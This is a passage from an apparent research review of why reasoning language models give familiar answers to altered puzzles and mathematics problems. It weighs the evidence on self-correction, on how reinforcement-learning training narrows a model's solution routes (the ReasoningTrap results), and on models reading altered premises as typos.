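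The 6.5% figure comes from a sample that contains only failures, so it does not measure how often models correct a wrong belief. Suppose models start 1,000 attempts from a wrong belief, and in 700 of them they correct it and solve the puzzle. A study of the 300 failures would find hardly any corrections, although the true rate was 70%.

The study suggests that these models do check their reasoning, but they often raised doubts and then resolved them badly. In 74% of the failed attempts, the model described something that wasn't in the screenshot, and in 66% it relied on an unsupported assumption about how such puzzles usually work. That assumption is the closest parallel to a remembered solution. But the study didn't change the premise of a familiar puzzle, and the model's wrong belief could come from misreading the screenshot.

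More thinking helped some models much more than others. Between the lowest and highest reasoning settings, Claude Sonnet 5.5's success rate rose from 29.6% to 74.4%, while Gemini 3.8 Flash's stayed between 29.6% and 33.6%. Differences in r between models could explain this, although extra thinking may also have improved how the models first read the puzzle.

The question of whether to walk or drive to the car wash produces a similar result in plain text. In *Committed Before Reasoning*, Jo (2026) tested it on Qwen3-8B, a small model that can answer with or without a long chain of thought. The model recommended walking in 194 of 210 answers. At least 85% of sampled answers recommended walking in every condition, including those where the prompt placed the car in the user's driveway. One chain of thought briefly mentioned that the car might already be parked near the car wash, but did not pursue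 the possibility.

Jo also used a second model, trained to answer questions about another model's internal activity, to predict the answer just before Qwen3-8B wrote it. The prediction was "walk" in 15 of 22 runs, compared with 17% of the time on unrelated text. It was "walk" in five of the six runs where Qwen3-8B then answered "drive". Jo suggests that walking was the default and that longer reasoning occasionally overrode it. This is preliminary evidence from one model and one question, whose deciding fact is unstated rather than altered.

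Other measurements suggest that models often settle on an answer later than this. *The Image Still Has a Say* (2026) tracked the options in multiple-choice questions about images. In only 33.8% of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's errors had the wrong option taken the lead for good by the midpoint of the reasoning. Garcia (2026), in *The Last Word Often Wins*, found that models had fixed their final answer early in fewer than 5% of cases. These results are compatible with an early choice of method, because a model can commit to a remainder argument in the first line before working out its result.

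There is also experimental evidence that models are less likely to change an earlier answer when they can see it. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked Google's Gemma 3 12B to choose between two latitudes for a city. They then gave it a chance to change its answer, sometimes with advice that they attributed to another model. It switched 32.5% of the time when they hid its first answer and 13.1% when they showed it. Seeing the first answer gave the model no new information about the city, so it had no good reason to switch less often. Gemma 3 is not a reasoning model, but the researchers found the same bias in an early version of o1.

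### Changes of approach partway through

A chain of thought sometimes contains a visible change of plan, such as "Wait, let's re-evaluate". In *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026) looked for these changes in more than a million traces, mostly from small Qwen and Llama models during reinforcement learning. About 6.3% of traces contained one, and those traces were usually less accurate. On competition mathematics, a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters got 28% of answers right when it changed approach and 66% when it didn't.

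Part of that gap probably arises because models change approach more often on problems they find hard. But when d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro compared a smaller Qwen model's attempts at the same mathematics problems, accuracy was still 8 points lower in traces where the model changed approach. A change of approach is therefore weak evidence that the model has found its mistake. Their method identified changes by explicit wording, so it would miss any that the model made without comment.

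Prompting the model to reconsider worked better. When the researchers asked the smaller model the same mathematics questions again and told it to reconsider, its accuracy rose from 32.2% to 40.6%. The model corrected 50,574 wrong answers and changed 23,500 right ones to wrong ones. These models could evidently solve some problems that they failed to correct on their own.

### When a problem looks easy

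A model may not check its method because the problem looks routine. In *Wrong and More Confident*, Akimitsu (2026) tested 38 models on 60 graduate economics problems, with and without an irrelevant passage. The passage lowered accuracy by 12.3 percentage points. Models that reason by default lost 11.4 points and models with no reasoning mode lost 13.9, a difference that could easily be chance. When models had to explain themselves, the final answer followed from the reasoning about as often with the passage (84.6% of cases) as without it (85.9%).

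The models also rated the problems 0.18 points easier on a ten-point scale when the passage was present, a difference that was only marginally significant (p = 0.071). The title's "more confident" overstates this result, because the models rated the difficulty in a separate request with instructions not to solve the problem, so they had no answer to be confident in.

The passage did the most damage on problems whose original versions the models had rated as easy. Accuracy fell by 17.6 points in the easiest-rated quarter and 6.1 in the hardest. The difference is partly because models never solved 42% of the hardest-rated problems even without the passage, so their accuracy on those could not fall. Still, one would expect this pattern if models check less when a problem looks simple, and famous puzzles look especially routine.

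Adding the passage made answers to repeated questions slightly more consistent in models without a reasoning mode, but less consistent in reasoning models. A reasoning model may therefore explain an answer confidently and still give a different one on another attempt. But this test, like *TuringSpace*, changed no premise. The original method was still correct in every version, so the errors show that the models were distracted, not that they kept using a method that no longer worked.

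### Recovery from inserted errors

Reasoning models usually recover when someone else inserts a mistake into their reasoning, which is evidence against a general inability to check it. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) interrupted correct chains of thought from nine models at five points. They inserted wrong steps, made-up facts, random characters or the start of an unrelated problem, then let the model continue. In most cases the models recovered almost every time, although early interruptions did more harm. The two strongest models stayed above 99% accuracy even when five wrong steps were inserted with a chance to reason between them.

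Expressing doubt seems to help the model. Models expressed doubt more often straight after an interruption, and adding the word "Wait" usually improved recovery a little. When the researchers had another model rewrite the reasoning so far in a more assertive style without changing its content, the reasoning model expressed less doubt afterwards and made more mistakes.

Ordinary language models are much worse at correcting errors in their own text than errors in a user's message. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) tested 14 ordinary models by placing the same error in either the user's message or the model's own answer. Accuracy was on average 64.5% lower when the error was in the model's own answer. Adding "Wait" removed most of this gap, and reasoning models showed little or none of it. Tsui attributes the reasoning models' better results to training data with many examples of corrections,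 which suggests that training for long reasoning can make models less likely to stick to what they have already written.

Models sometimes recover from an error without visibly correcting it. Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, inserted arithmetic errors such as 3 + 4 = 6 into reasoning about grade-school problems. In 55% to 78% of cases, three DeepSeek-R1 models carried the error through to the end of the chain of thought but then gave the correct final answer. This also happened with newly written problems, so memorised answers can't fully explain it.

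The researchers then found a pattern of internal activity that distinguished these recoveries from ordinary correct answers. Strengthening it in a small Qwen model raised accuracy on the corrupted problems from 77% to nearly 90%, and weakening it lowered accuracy to just above 50%. The pattern therefore affects whether the model corrects the error.

### Why recovery may fail on altered problems

This ability rarely helps models with their own mistakes. Without an inserted error, Phan and colleagues found a wrong chain of thought followed by a right answer in at most 1.9% of questions. Most chains were correct to begin with, so a fairer measure is the share of wrong chains that were followed by a right answer, which was about 11% for the model with the 1.9% figure. Tsui similarly found that ordinary models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of their own natural errors when those errors appeared in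 the user's message.

An inserted error is often easy to spot because it is a false statement that the model would be unlikely to write, but a misapplied method may contain no false statement until the conclusion. Every calculation in o1's remainder argument was correct, so rechecking the arithmetic would not have exposed the mistake. The model had not checked what the argument could prove.

The insertion studies also start from problems where the usual method works. Von Recum and colleagues kept only problems that all their models had already solved. After an interruption, a model can recover by returning to the solution it would normally give. On an altered problem, that tendency would lead it back to the wrong method. High recovery rates may therefore partly reflect the same tendency that causes failures on altered problems.

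Timing and style may matter too. Models choose a method near the start of their reasoning, which is where von Recum and colleagues found that interruptions did the most harm. A remembered solution is also likely to sound as confident as a textbook, and their rewriting experiment suggests that a confident style suppresses doubt. No one has yet shown that either effect causes errors on altered problems.

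A direct test would be to give a model an altered problem with the first few lines of the recalled method already written, then count how often it abandons that method at each later step. This would estimate r. Starting other runs with the first few lines of a correct method would show how often the model can finish the problem when it begins with the right method.

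## The view that training for long reasoning strengthens the habit

Tsui's tests suggest that training for long reasoning helps models correct their own errors. The training account predicts that the same training makes models worse at altered problems, because it rewards standard solution routes so consistently that models become more likely to follow them. Both could be true, because a model can get better at catching mistakes in a calculation without checking whether the problem calls for it.

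### What the reward encourages

Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a standard problem and six end with the right answer. A program gives those six a reward of 1 and the other two a reward of 0. GRPO, a widely used training procedure, subtracts the average reward (0.75) from each reward and divides by the standard deviation (0.43). Each right attempt scores +0.58 and each wrong one −1.73. GRPO then raises or lowers the probability of each attempt in proportion to its score.

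Suppose five of the six correct attempts went straight to the textbook method, while the sixth first checked the problem for unusual conditions. All six get the same score, so five of the six rewards go to attempts that skipped the check. Such attempts will probably be more common in the next round, and so receive an even larger share of the reward.

A simplified model shows how this builds up. If the model picks a route with probability p, the expected push towards that route is

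push = p × (reward for the route − average reward)

If the textbook route has a probability of 60%, the careful route 20% and wrong answers 20%, the average reward is 0.8. The push is then 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12 for the textbook route and 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 for the careful one, so the gap between them grows even though both routes are always right. It stops growing only when the wrong answers are gone, because every reward then equals the average.

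d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, describe the same feedback loop (RLVR is short for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the kind of training described here). In their idealised model, a solution with a small early lead eventually takes over. A solution that has become rare is also hard to bring back, since it seldom turns up among the attempts and so seldom earns a reward.

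The other half of the argument is that standard training problems have no unusual conditions, so a model isn't penalized for ignoring them. Looking for them earns no extra reward, and may reduce it if the extra text uses up the token limit. The reward therefore doesn't favor close reading over quick recognition. Altered problems in the training set would help only where the remembered solution leads to a wrong answer.

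This argument is about incentives, and its strength depends on the problems used in training. A developer who included many altered problems whose answers differ from those of the originals would be training against the habit.

### The ReasoningTrap tests

The most direct evidence comes from *Reasoning Model is Stubborn*, by researchers at the South Korean university KAIST and the company AITRICS. Their dataset, ReasoningTrap, has 84 altered mathematics problems and 80 puzzle items based on ten well-known puzzles. The mathematics problems include 34 from AIME, a competition for strong American high-school students, and 50 from MATH-500.

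GPT-4o-mini wrote five variants of each mathematics problem, each with an unusual condition meant to change the solution. The reasoning model o3-mini then solved the variants and checked that they were valid, solvable and different from the original.

The puzzles are much easier. In one, the solver must measure exactly 3 gallons with a set of jugs that includes a 3-gallon jug. In another, twelve coins are all identical, but one is rumoured to be heavier, and the solver must say which is heavier. A third adapts the thought experiment about a full hotel with infinitely many rooms. The solver must explain how an attendant can make space for a new car in an infinite car park that is only partly full.

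The researchers ran each problem 16 times on pairs of models, one with long reasoning and one without. The table gives the percentage of right answers for the five pairs that are easiest to compare.

| Pair, without → with long reasoning | Altered AIME | Altered MATH-500 | Altered puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, thinking off → on | 43 → 30 | 47 → 31 | 68 → 37 |
| Qwen3-235B, thinking off → on | 43 → 21 | 54 → 23 | 65 → 38 |
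| DeepSeek V3 → DeepSeek R1 | 46 → 40 | 47 → 38 | 54 → 51 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking off → on | 51 → 47 | 36 → 32 | 73 → 53 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking off → on | 52 → 46 | 50 → 48 | 66 → 66 |

The two Qwen3 models did far worse with thinking on. The other losses on mathematics were mostly small compared with the margins of error, which are about 7 points for the altered AIME problems. Gemini 2.5 Flash's scores hardly changed on the puzzles or on MATH-500. The reasoning model QwQ-32B beat the ordinary Qwen2.5-32B on the puzzles, 38% to 30%.

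A model might fail because it misunderstood the new condition, so the researchers also calculated a score that leaves out such attempts. GPT-4o-mini compared the first 15 paragraphs of each attempt with the correct solution to the altered problem. An attempt passed if part of it resembled any step of that solution:

filtered score = right answers among attempts that passed ÷ attempts that passed

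On this measure, turning thinking on lowered Qwen3-32B's score from 45% to 33% on the altered AIME problems and from 74% to 38% on the puzzles. With thinking on, 96% of its puzzle attempts passed the check, so most of its failures there came after a promising start. QwQ-32B's advantage on the puzzles disappeared (39% against 41%), and Claude's small losses on mathematics shrank to about one percentage point.

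The check is imprecise. The published figures imply that, with Qwen3-32B in thinking mode, about one in six of the altered AIME attempts that failed the check still reached the right answer. Some of those may have been lucky guesses, but others probably did take the condition into account.

### What the chains of thought contain

The researchers describe three patterns in the failed attempts. In "interpretation overload", the model switches between several readings of a clear question. In "input distrust", it treats the question as if it contained a typo or a translation error. In "partial instruction attention", it follows only some of the instructions, usually the last or most prominent ones.

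To measure how far a chain of thought slipped back towards the familiar solution, they split it into paragraphs and turned each one into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text. They then compared each paragraph with the solutions to the original and altered problems:

contamination ratio = paragraphs closer to the original solution ÷ all paragraphs

If 12 of 30 paragraphs are closer to the original solution, the contamination ratio is 40%. Contamination made little difference to the filtered score until the ratio passed roughly that level, when the score dropped sharply. In attempts that ended with a wrong answer, contamination also grew as the reasoning went on.

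The 40% threshold comes from a correlation, so it doesn't show that familiar material causes the failure. A model that has already gone wrong will write text that resembles the original solution. Similarity is also only a rough measure of how much the model relies on that solution. If a model writes "the usual method would be to weigh four coins against four, but these coins are identical", the paragraph may count as contaminated even though it rejects the usual method.

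### Stopping early and ruling out typos

The researchers tried two remedies on Qwen3-32B with thinking on. First, they cut off the chain of thought at a token limit and made the model answer immediately. Second, they added a statement that the problem had no typographical errors and that the model must follow the instructions as written. They tested three wordings of the statement, and the table shows the one that worked best on the altered problems.

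| Percentage of right answers | Altered AIME | Original AIME | Altered MATH-500 | Original MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 29.6 | 72.8 | 30.6 | 85.5 |
| Lowest limit (2,000 tokens) | 51.5 | 28.7 | 42.0 | 68.0 |
| Middle limit (6,000 for AIME, 4,000 for MATH-500) | 39.7 | 50.0 | 36.0 | 76.5 |
| Highest limit (10,000 for AIME, 6,000 for MATH-500) | 36.0 | 57.4 | 34.0 | 81.0 |
| "No typos" statement, best wording | 42.7 | 75.7 | 40.5 | 85.5 |

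When limited to 2,000 tokens, Qwen3-32B did much better on the altered AIME problems and much worse on the originals than with a larger budget. It evidently could solve many of the altered problems quickly but went wrong when it kept going. This is hard to reconcile with a simple version of the unchecked-commitment account, in which the model makes its mistake at the start and only justifies it afterward.

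A short limit on reasoning is a poor general remedy because it hurts performance on the original problems. More reasoning can also help. On the altered MATH-500 problems, OpenAI's o4-mini solved 26.5% at its lowest reasoning setting and 38.5% at its highest.

The statement about typos raised Qwen3-32B's score on the altered AIME problems to 42.7%, close to its 43.4% with thinking off. On the altered MATH-500 problems, it closed about 60% of the gap between thinking on and thinking off. The researchers stress that the habit persisted, and the other two wordings helped less. Even so, much of the drop in Qwen3-32B's scores with thinking on may have come from treating the altered wording as a possible mistake, which the charitable-reading account would explain better than a tendency to follow a standard route would.

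### How well this tests the training account

Four of the five pairs in the first table compare a single model with thinking off and on. Both modes share the same training, so the difference shows what happens when the model thinks at length, not what the training changed. The drop could still come from habits that training built into the thinking mode, but this comparison can't separate their effect from that of thinking at length.

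Comparing models before and after further training is more informative, but the results are mixed. Qwen2.5-7B solved 51% of the altered AIME problems, while four models trained from it with different reward schemes solved between 33% and 44%. On the altered MATH-500 problems, two of the four did slightly better than Qwen2.5-7B and two did clearly worse. A fifth model trained from Qwen2.5-7B solved only 5% of the altered AIME problems, but it did about as well as Qwen2.5-7B on the altered MATH-500 problems, so the 5% may be due to a technical fault.

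At other sizes, some of the reasoning models did better. Sky-T1 solved 52% of the altered AIME problems, compared with 46% for Qwen2.5-32B, the model it is based on. But its filtered score fell from 59% to 57%, because 87% of its attempts passed the check, up from 76%. When a model interprets the condition correctly more often, its filtered score includes more of the hard problems, so the score can fall even as the model solves more problems overall. The project's claim that every reasoning model it tested is rigid depends heavily on the filtered score.

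The sets are also small. One altered AIME problem changes the score by about 3 percentage points, and the 80 puzzle items are based on only ten puzzles, so they provide less evidence than 80 separate puzzles would.

Some of the machine-written problems have wrong answers. In one sample from the paper, the task is to find all real x such that (x² + 2x + 1)/(x² − 1) = 2. The answer key lists 3 and −1, but −1 makes the denominator zero, so 3 is the only solution. In another, the task is to find the smallest positive value of (abc − def)/(ghi), using the digits 1 to 9 once each, where the first six letters stand for consecutive integers. The key gives 1/36, but (1 × 5 × 6 − 2 × 3 × 4)/(7 × 8 × 9) equals 1/84, which is smaller. In a third, the task is to find the least value of a sum in which one number can be anything above 1, so no least value exists.

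These are three of the six mathematics samples in the paper. Such errors could exaggerate the effect, because a model that reasons carefully enough to rule out x = −1 gets no credit for it. But they can't explain Qwen3-32B's 30-point drop on the puzzles, where the answers are obvious.

ReasoningTrap acknowledges that it did not isolate which part of reinforcement learning causes the rigidity, and that its problems cover only mathematics and puzzles. On another dataset of altered problems, thinking models did better than the others. ReasoningTrap is therefore good evidence that long thinking can hurt some models on altered problems, but much weaker evidence that the training is the cause.

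### Training narrows the range of solutions

Other research compares models before and after reinforcement learning on ordinary problems. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) measured how often one attempt succeeds (pass@1) and how often at least one of 256 attempts succeeds (pass@256). Pass@256 estimates how many problems a model can solve at all.

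Researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on competition mathematics. After training, the model solved many more problems on a single attempt (pass@1), but slightly fewer when given 256 attempts at each (pass@256). On the training problems, pass@1 rose from 9.9% to 42.5%, while pass@256 fell from 67.2% to 64.3%. On new problems of the same kind, pass@1 rose from 10.2% to 28.3%, while pass@256 fell from 69.1% to 63.9%.

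In another test, on the 30 AIME problems from 2024, the base model (the model before reinforcement learning) solved 23 at least once. A version trained with reinforcement learning solved 19 of those 23 and no others. Yue and colleagues concluded that the training makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce. They suggest that the model's earlier training guides it towards sensible attempts but also away from unusual ones, because those mostly fail and receive no reward. In contrast, training on a stronger model's chains of thought let the model solve more problems.

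The main objection is that a base model with hundreds of attempts can reach some right answers by luck. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, counted a problem as solved only if another AI model judged both the reasoning and the answer correct. On that measure, a trained 32-billion-parameter Qwen model beat its base model at every number of attempts up to 1,024. Yue and colleagues had checked for lucky guesses by hand on far fewer problems, and found at least one valid solution for 24 of the 25 hardest grade-school problems that their base model solved.

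Wen and colleagues also proved a result that bears on altered problems. Let α be the chance that sound reasoning leads to a right answer, β the chance that unsound reasoning does, c the share of attempts with sound reasoning, and σ the standard deviation of the rewards. With many attempts, the average GRPO scores are

sound reasoning: (1 − c)(α − β)/σ

unsound reasoning: −c(α − β)/σ

So if α is larger than β, rewarding only the final answer favours sound reasoning. On a standard problem, however, the textbook method is sound, so this result is compatible with training that strengthens it. On a problem like the altered chameleon puzzle, an unsound argument can reach the right answer as often as a sound one. When it does, α equals β and the reward favours neither.

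Later studies support both sides. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) looked at 29 grade-school problems that a small Qwen model got right only after training. The base model solved all 29 within 64 attempts, but longer training also modestly improved reasoning. *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) points out that some gains come from finishing within the token limit. It counts a gain as new knowledge only if the base model finished eight attempts and got them all wrong, and it found few such gains.

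Narrowing is common in standard training, but reinforcement learning can also teach a model to solve new problems. In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026), the base model solved none of the hardest problems in an artificial grammar task in 1,024 attempts. After reinforcement learning, it solved some of them within 16 attempts. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) raised both pass@1 and pass@256 by giving models guidance from a teacher on problems at the edge of their ability.

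### The first step narrows most

The method a model tries first matters most on an altered problem, and there is good evidence that training narrows this choice in particular. In *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside*, Zhou and Li (2026) used Countdown, a game in which a player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, 4, 5, 7 and 9 can make 24 as 4 × 7 − 9 + 5. A computer can list every solution, so Zhou and Li could see which ones a model had stopped finding.

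Between an early stage of training and the end, a small Qwen model's single-attempt accuracy rose from 5.1% to 28.5%, while the share of all valid solutions it found in 320 attempts fell from 33.7% to 11.1%. Most of the change in the model's probabilities was at the start of its responses. Per token, they shifted 16 times as much before the first arithmetic operation as after it.

Zhou and Li then wrote the opening of the solution for the model, with text such as "Let me try: 4 ×". For openings that the model rarely chose, this raised the rate of successful solutions from 1.8% to 21.2%. The rate with a supplied opening had been 11.3% at the early stage of training, so the model had become better at finishing these solutions, but it had almost stopped starting them on its own. Prompts that asked for a particular method did not restore the lost variety.

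In terms of the unchecked-commitment account, this training made the model more likely to start with its favoured method. It might do the same on a famous puzzle, although every favoured opening in Countdown can still lead to a right answer. Zhou and Li found a similar early narrowing in larger Qwen models on six mathematics benchmarks.

d'Aliberti and colleagues found narrowing across five kinds of task, including colouring graphs and writing Python code. They measured the chance that two right answers from a model use different solutions. For Qwen2.5-3B, this chance fell in 14 of 15 comparisons before and after training. Before training, the model solved 73 of 128 Python problems in more than one way, but after one kind of training it did so for as few as 22.

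Leading models also vary little in the answers they give. On 128 graph-colouring problems, all 1,024 answers from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol were correct, but eight attempts at a problem produced only 1.16 different colourings on average. Reinforcement learning may be the reason, but d'Aliberti and colleagues had no earlier version of GPT-5.6 Sol to compare it with.

Developers can avoid some of this narrowing. When d'Aliberti and colleagues saved one example of each solution a model had found and kept training the model on all of them equally, both accuracy and variety rose. Zhou and Li found that OLMo-3, an open model trained in several stages, kept much of its early variety after reinforcement learning.

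Repeated examples can also have effects that ordinary tests miss. In *Fine Until Fine-Tuned* (Sheikh, 2026), a model trained about eight times on each of the same few hundred solutions had an accuracy of 95.4%, which fell to 86.0% after one round of unrelated training. Models that saw a new solution to the same problems each time did not lose accuracy. The study trained models on written solutions rather than with reinforcement learning, and it did not alter the test problems.

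### Training can bring back memorised answers

Reinforcement learning can also make a model more likely to use an answer it has memorised. Researchers noticed that Qwen2.5-Math models improved on familiar benchmarks even when the rewards were random or went to wrong answers. Such rewards can teach little mathematics, so the improvement must mostly come from something the models already had. The same model family could often solve MATH-500 problems without seeing the end of the question.

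Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, looked for the cause inside Qwen2.5-Math-7B. As the model was trained with incorrect rewards, the answers to MATH-500 problems became more predictable to it, but the full text of problem and answer became less predictable. One would expect this if the model was learning to recall answers rather than to understand the problems better.

They then focused on questions that the model got wrong before this training and right afterwards, which they treated as memorised. Resetting part of layers 18 to 20 (of 28) to their values from before this training cut accuracy on these MATH-500 questions from 98% to 86%. The base model already scored 78% when tested on this group, so the reset removed 12 of the 20 points gained. On LiveMathBench, a benchmark with no sign of leaked answers, the same reset made no difference.

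The effect depends on what a model has memorised. Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-2 showed no sign of it, and it was weaker in Qwen3-8B. Yan and colleagues limit their claim about the mechanism to the Qwen2.5 family. Treating every newly solved question as memorised is also imprecise, since some may have been solved because of better formatting.

The experiment shows that reinforcement learning can strengthen a memorised shortcut without adding any mathematical knowledge. A model that relied on such a shortcut would probably give the original answer to an altered problem. But in many failures on altered problems, the model applies a remembered method to new numbers, as o1 did in its chameleon argument. Yan and colleagues did not test whether training also strengthens that tendency.

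## The view that the model answers the question it thinks was meant

On the charitable-reading account, a model that gives the original answer to an altered problem may have noticed the change and taken it for a mistake. People misquote famous puzzles. Someone who sends the cowboy riddle with "Monday" at the end has probably misremembered it, and a helpful friend might well give the usual answer, that the day is the name of the cowboy's horse.

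### Why a reader might discount the change

People often correct what others say as they interpret it. *A model of rational interlocutors* (Wu and Cai, 2026) describes an experiment in which Gibson and colleagues played listeners odd sentences such as "the mother gave the candle the daughter". Listeners sometimes took this to mean that the mother gave the candle to the daughter. They did so more often when the speaker had a strong foreign accent, presumably because they expected more mistakes. The accent made a difference when one small edit would produce a sensible sentence, but not when two were needed.

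Altered puzzles are prone to this kind of repair because their makers keep the edits small. The altered chameleon puzzle, for example, changes a single digit. Models also encounter many mistakes in ordinary use and handle many of them well. *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors* (2025) tested questions with typos in up to 16 tokens and found that larger models kept more of their accuracy than smaller ones.

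A trivial question is also a strange thing to ask. The philosopher Paul Grice argued that cooperative speakers follow maxims such as being relevant and giving neither too much information nor too little (*Pragmatic Theories Enhance Understanding of Implied Meanings in LLMs*, 2025). Many altered riddles keep the closing "How is this possible?", which suggests something needs explaining. If nothing does, the reader has some reason to think the writer left out the puzzling part.

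The same maxims can count against ignoring a change, because someone who writes that a pair of rabbits is "permanently infertile" presumably has a reason for including those words.

### Weighing a slip against a deliberate change

One way to model this is as communication over a noisy channel, where the words that arrive may differ from the ones the writer intended. The reader compares the questions the writer might have had in mind:

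P(meant | written) ∝ P(written | meant) × P(meant)

P(meant) is how likely people are to ask a particular question. P(written | meant) is how likely someone who wants to ask that question is to write this exact text. The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", so the reader multiplies the two probabilities for each possible question and compares the results.

Suppose 10,000 people send a model the chameleon puzzle. 9,990 want the original, with 13 purple chameleons, and 10 want the altered version, with 15. One in 100 of the first group types 15 by mistake, perhaps because the next number in the puzzle is 15. The model receives about 100 messages with 15 by mistake and 10 with 15 on purpose, so a message with 15 has a 91% chance of being a mistake.

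More explicit wording changes the result. Suppose half of the deliberate writers add that they have checked the numbers, as do one in 100 of the people who slipped, since people sometimes vouch for text they haven't read closely. Or suppose the writer states outright that the island has as many purple chameleons as yellow ones. All ten deliberate writers include that sentence, but only one in a million of the others would write it by accident. These numbers are illustrative.

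| What the message says | Writers who wanted the original | Writers who wanted the altered version | Chance that the writer wanted the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 purple chameleons | about 100 | 10 | 91% |
| 15 purple chameleons, and "I have checked the numbers" | about 1 | 5 | 17% |
| As many purple chameleons as yellow ones | about 0.01 | 10 | 0.1% |

The familiar reading is more likely only if the original question is common enough, compared with the altered version, to outweigh the rarity of the slip. With a slip rate of one in 100, people must ask the original over 100 times as often as the altered version. The rate that matters is for this particular slip, and it may be much lower than the rate of slips in general. If only one person in 10,000 typed 15 for 13, the chance in the first row would fall from 91% to 9%.

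Some failures are much harder to excuse on this view than others. *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* describes a puzzle whose text included "this is not a Tower of Hanoi problem" (the Tower of Hanoi is a well-known puzzle about moving discs between pegs). A model took the statement for a typo and solved the Tower of Hanoi anyway. It is hard to see how a typo could have produced that sentence.

On the other hand, suspicion is sometimes correct, since at least one problem in the same collection really is faulty.

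### Different behaviours with the same score

Even when the familiar reading is probably right, the formula doesn't determine how a model should respond. The model could point out that the question looks mistyped and answer both versions, silently answer the original, or misread the question and never register the change. A score based on the altered problem's answer doesn't distinguish between the last two, and it may give no credit for answering both versions either.

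In the first row of the table, silently answering the original puzzle fails the 10 people who meant what they wrote. The other 100 get the answer they wanted but don't find out that they typed the wrong number, so they might paste the faulty puzzle into a worksheet. Answering both versions serves everyone and takes a sentence or two. The model can say that it can't be done with 13 purple chameleons, and that with 15 you pair them with the yellow ones.

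When a model misses a change to a problem, the user is no better off than if it had detected the change, assumed it was a mistake, and answered the original question without saying so. But the two failures need different remedies, because training a model to mention suspected mistakes won't help if it hasn't detected the change.

Existing counts mostly don't separate these cases. Malek and colleagues counted wrong answers whose solution was almost the same as the original puzzle's. Out of 97 altered puzzles, they found 31 from GPT-4o, 22 from o1, 20 from Gemini 2.5 Pro and 14 from Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They note that the models sometimes gave these solutions without acknowledging that the puzzle was different. The totals don't show how often that happened, or how often a model had detected the difference but didn't mention it.

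The riddle study by Fascendini and colleagues discouraged the most helpful response, which was to offer two readings of the riddle. Its prompt asked for "one definitive answer", and its marking rules gave no credit for a reply with more than one. The rules also classed such replies as ambiguous, and the analysis excluded them. It excluded only 87 of 5,400 replies for any reason, so the models rarely offered two readings under these instructions. They might do so more often in an ordinary conversation.

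### The dispute over irrelevant clauses

The best-known argument over whether models were making reasonable guesses concerns added text rather than changed premises. Besides changing names and numbers, *GSM-Symbolic* added remarks that sounded relevant but should not have affected the answer. In one question, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct total is 190, but o1-mini subtracted the five small ones and answered 185.

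In another question, Liam buys school supplies that cost $291 in total. The task is to work out what he should pay now, with the added detail that prices were 10% lower last year. An early version of o1, o1-preview, took 10% off and answered $261.90.

Such remarks lowered accuracy from 94.9% to 63.1% for GPT-4o, from 94.5% to 66.0% for o1-mini and from 92.7% to 77.4% for o1-preview. The researchers suggested that the models were matching patterns from their training data and turning statements into calculations without understanding them.

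The charitable reply is that people expect a remark to matter because otherwise there would be no reason to make it. Wu and Cai describe a similar habit in listeners, who infer from "pick up the tall cup" that there is also a short one. Listeners also find the tall cup sooner if a short one is in view.

A re-run in March 2026 supports this reply. The original questions with added remarks were not public, so the re-run used new ones with remarks written by Claude Opus 4.6. It tested GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Accuracy on the full set of 945 questions fell by about as much as in 2024, but many of the remarks could reasonably have affected the answer. One stated that three of a basketball player's shots had been "confirmed as 2-pointers instead of 3-pointers", which would change a points total.

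GPT-5.5 then sorted the remarks and judged only 117 of the 945 to be truly irrelevant. On those questions, accuracy fell by 0 to 2 percentage points, statistically indistinguishable from no change. The result was similar when Claude Opus 4.6 did the sorting, although it kept about three times as many questions. Newer models can't fully explain the small drop, because the re-run used the version of GPT-4o that was current when *GSM-Symbolic* came out.

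This is good evidence that ambiguous remarks caused most of the drop in the re-run. It is weaker evidence about the 2024 results, which came from different questions. The remark about the kiwis is hardly ambiguous, since a small kiwi is still a kiwi. The sorting may also have made the test too easy. A language model misled by a remark might label it relevant, and the sorting would then remove the remarks that mislead language models.

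A 2024 result also fits poorly with the charitable reply. Researchers gave two small models eight worked examples, each with an irrelevant remark that the solution ignored. Llama-3-8B did no better afterwards, and a Phi-3 model from Microsoft did slightly worse. A person would probably have learned to ignore the remarks. In another experiment that Wu and Cai describe, listeners showed no sign of the inference about the short cup when the speaker kept using too many or too few words and mislabelling things. Still, we can conclude little about stronger models from two small ones' failure to learn from examples.

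The dispute carries over only partly to altered premises, because a charitable reader uses an added remark, assuming it matters, but ignores a changed premise, assuming it is a mistake. A model that took every word seriously would subtract the small kiwis and also accept that the rabbits can't breed.

The noisy-channel formula could in principle justify both responses, since people often mistype a digit but rarely type a whole clause by accident. It would not justify ignoring an explicit statement such as the one about the Tower of Hanoi, so the re-run doesn't show that models' errors on altered premises are reasonable. It does show how much a result can depend on questionable test items.

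### Altered problems with more than one good answer

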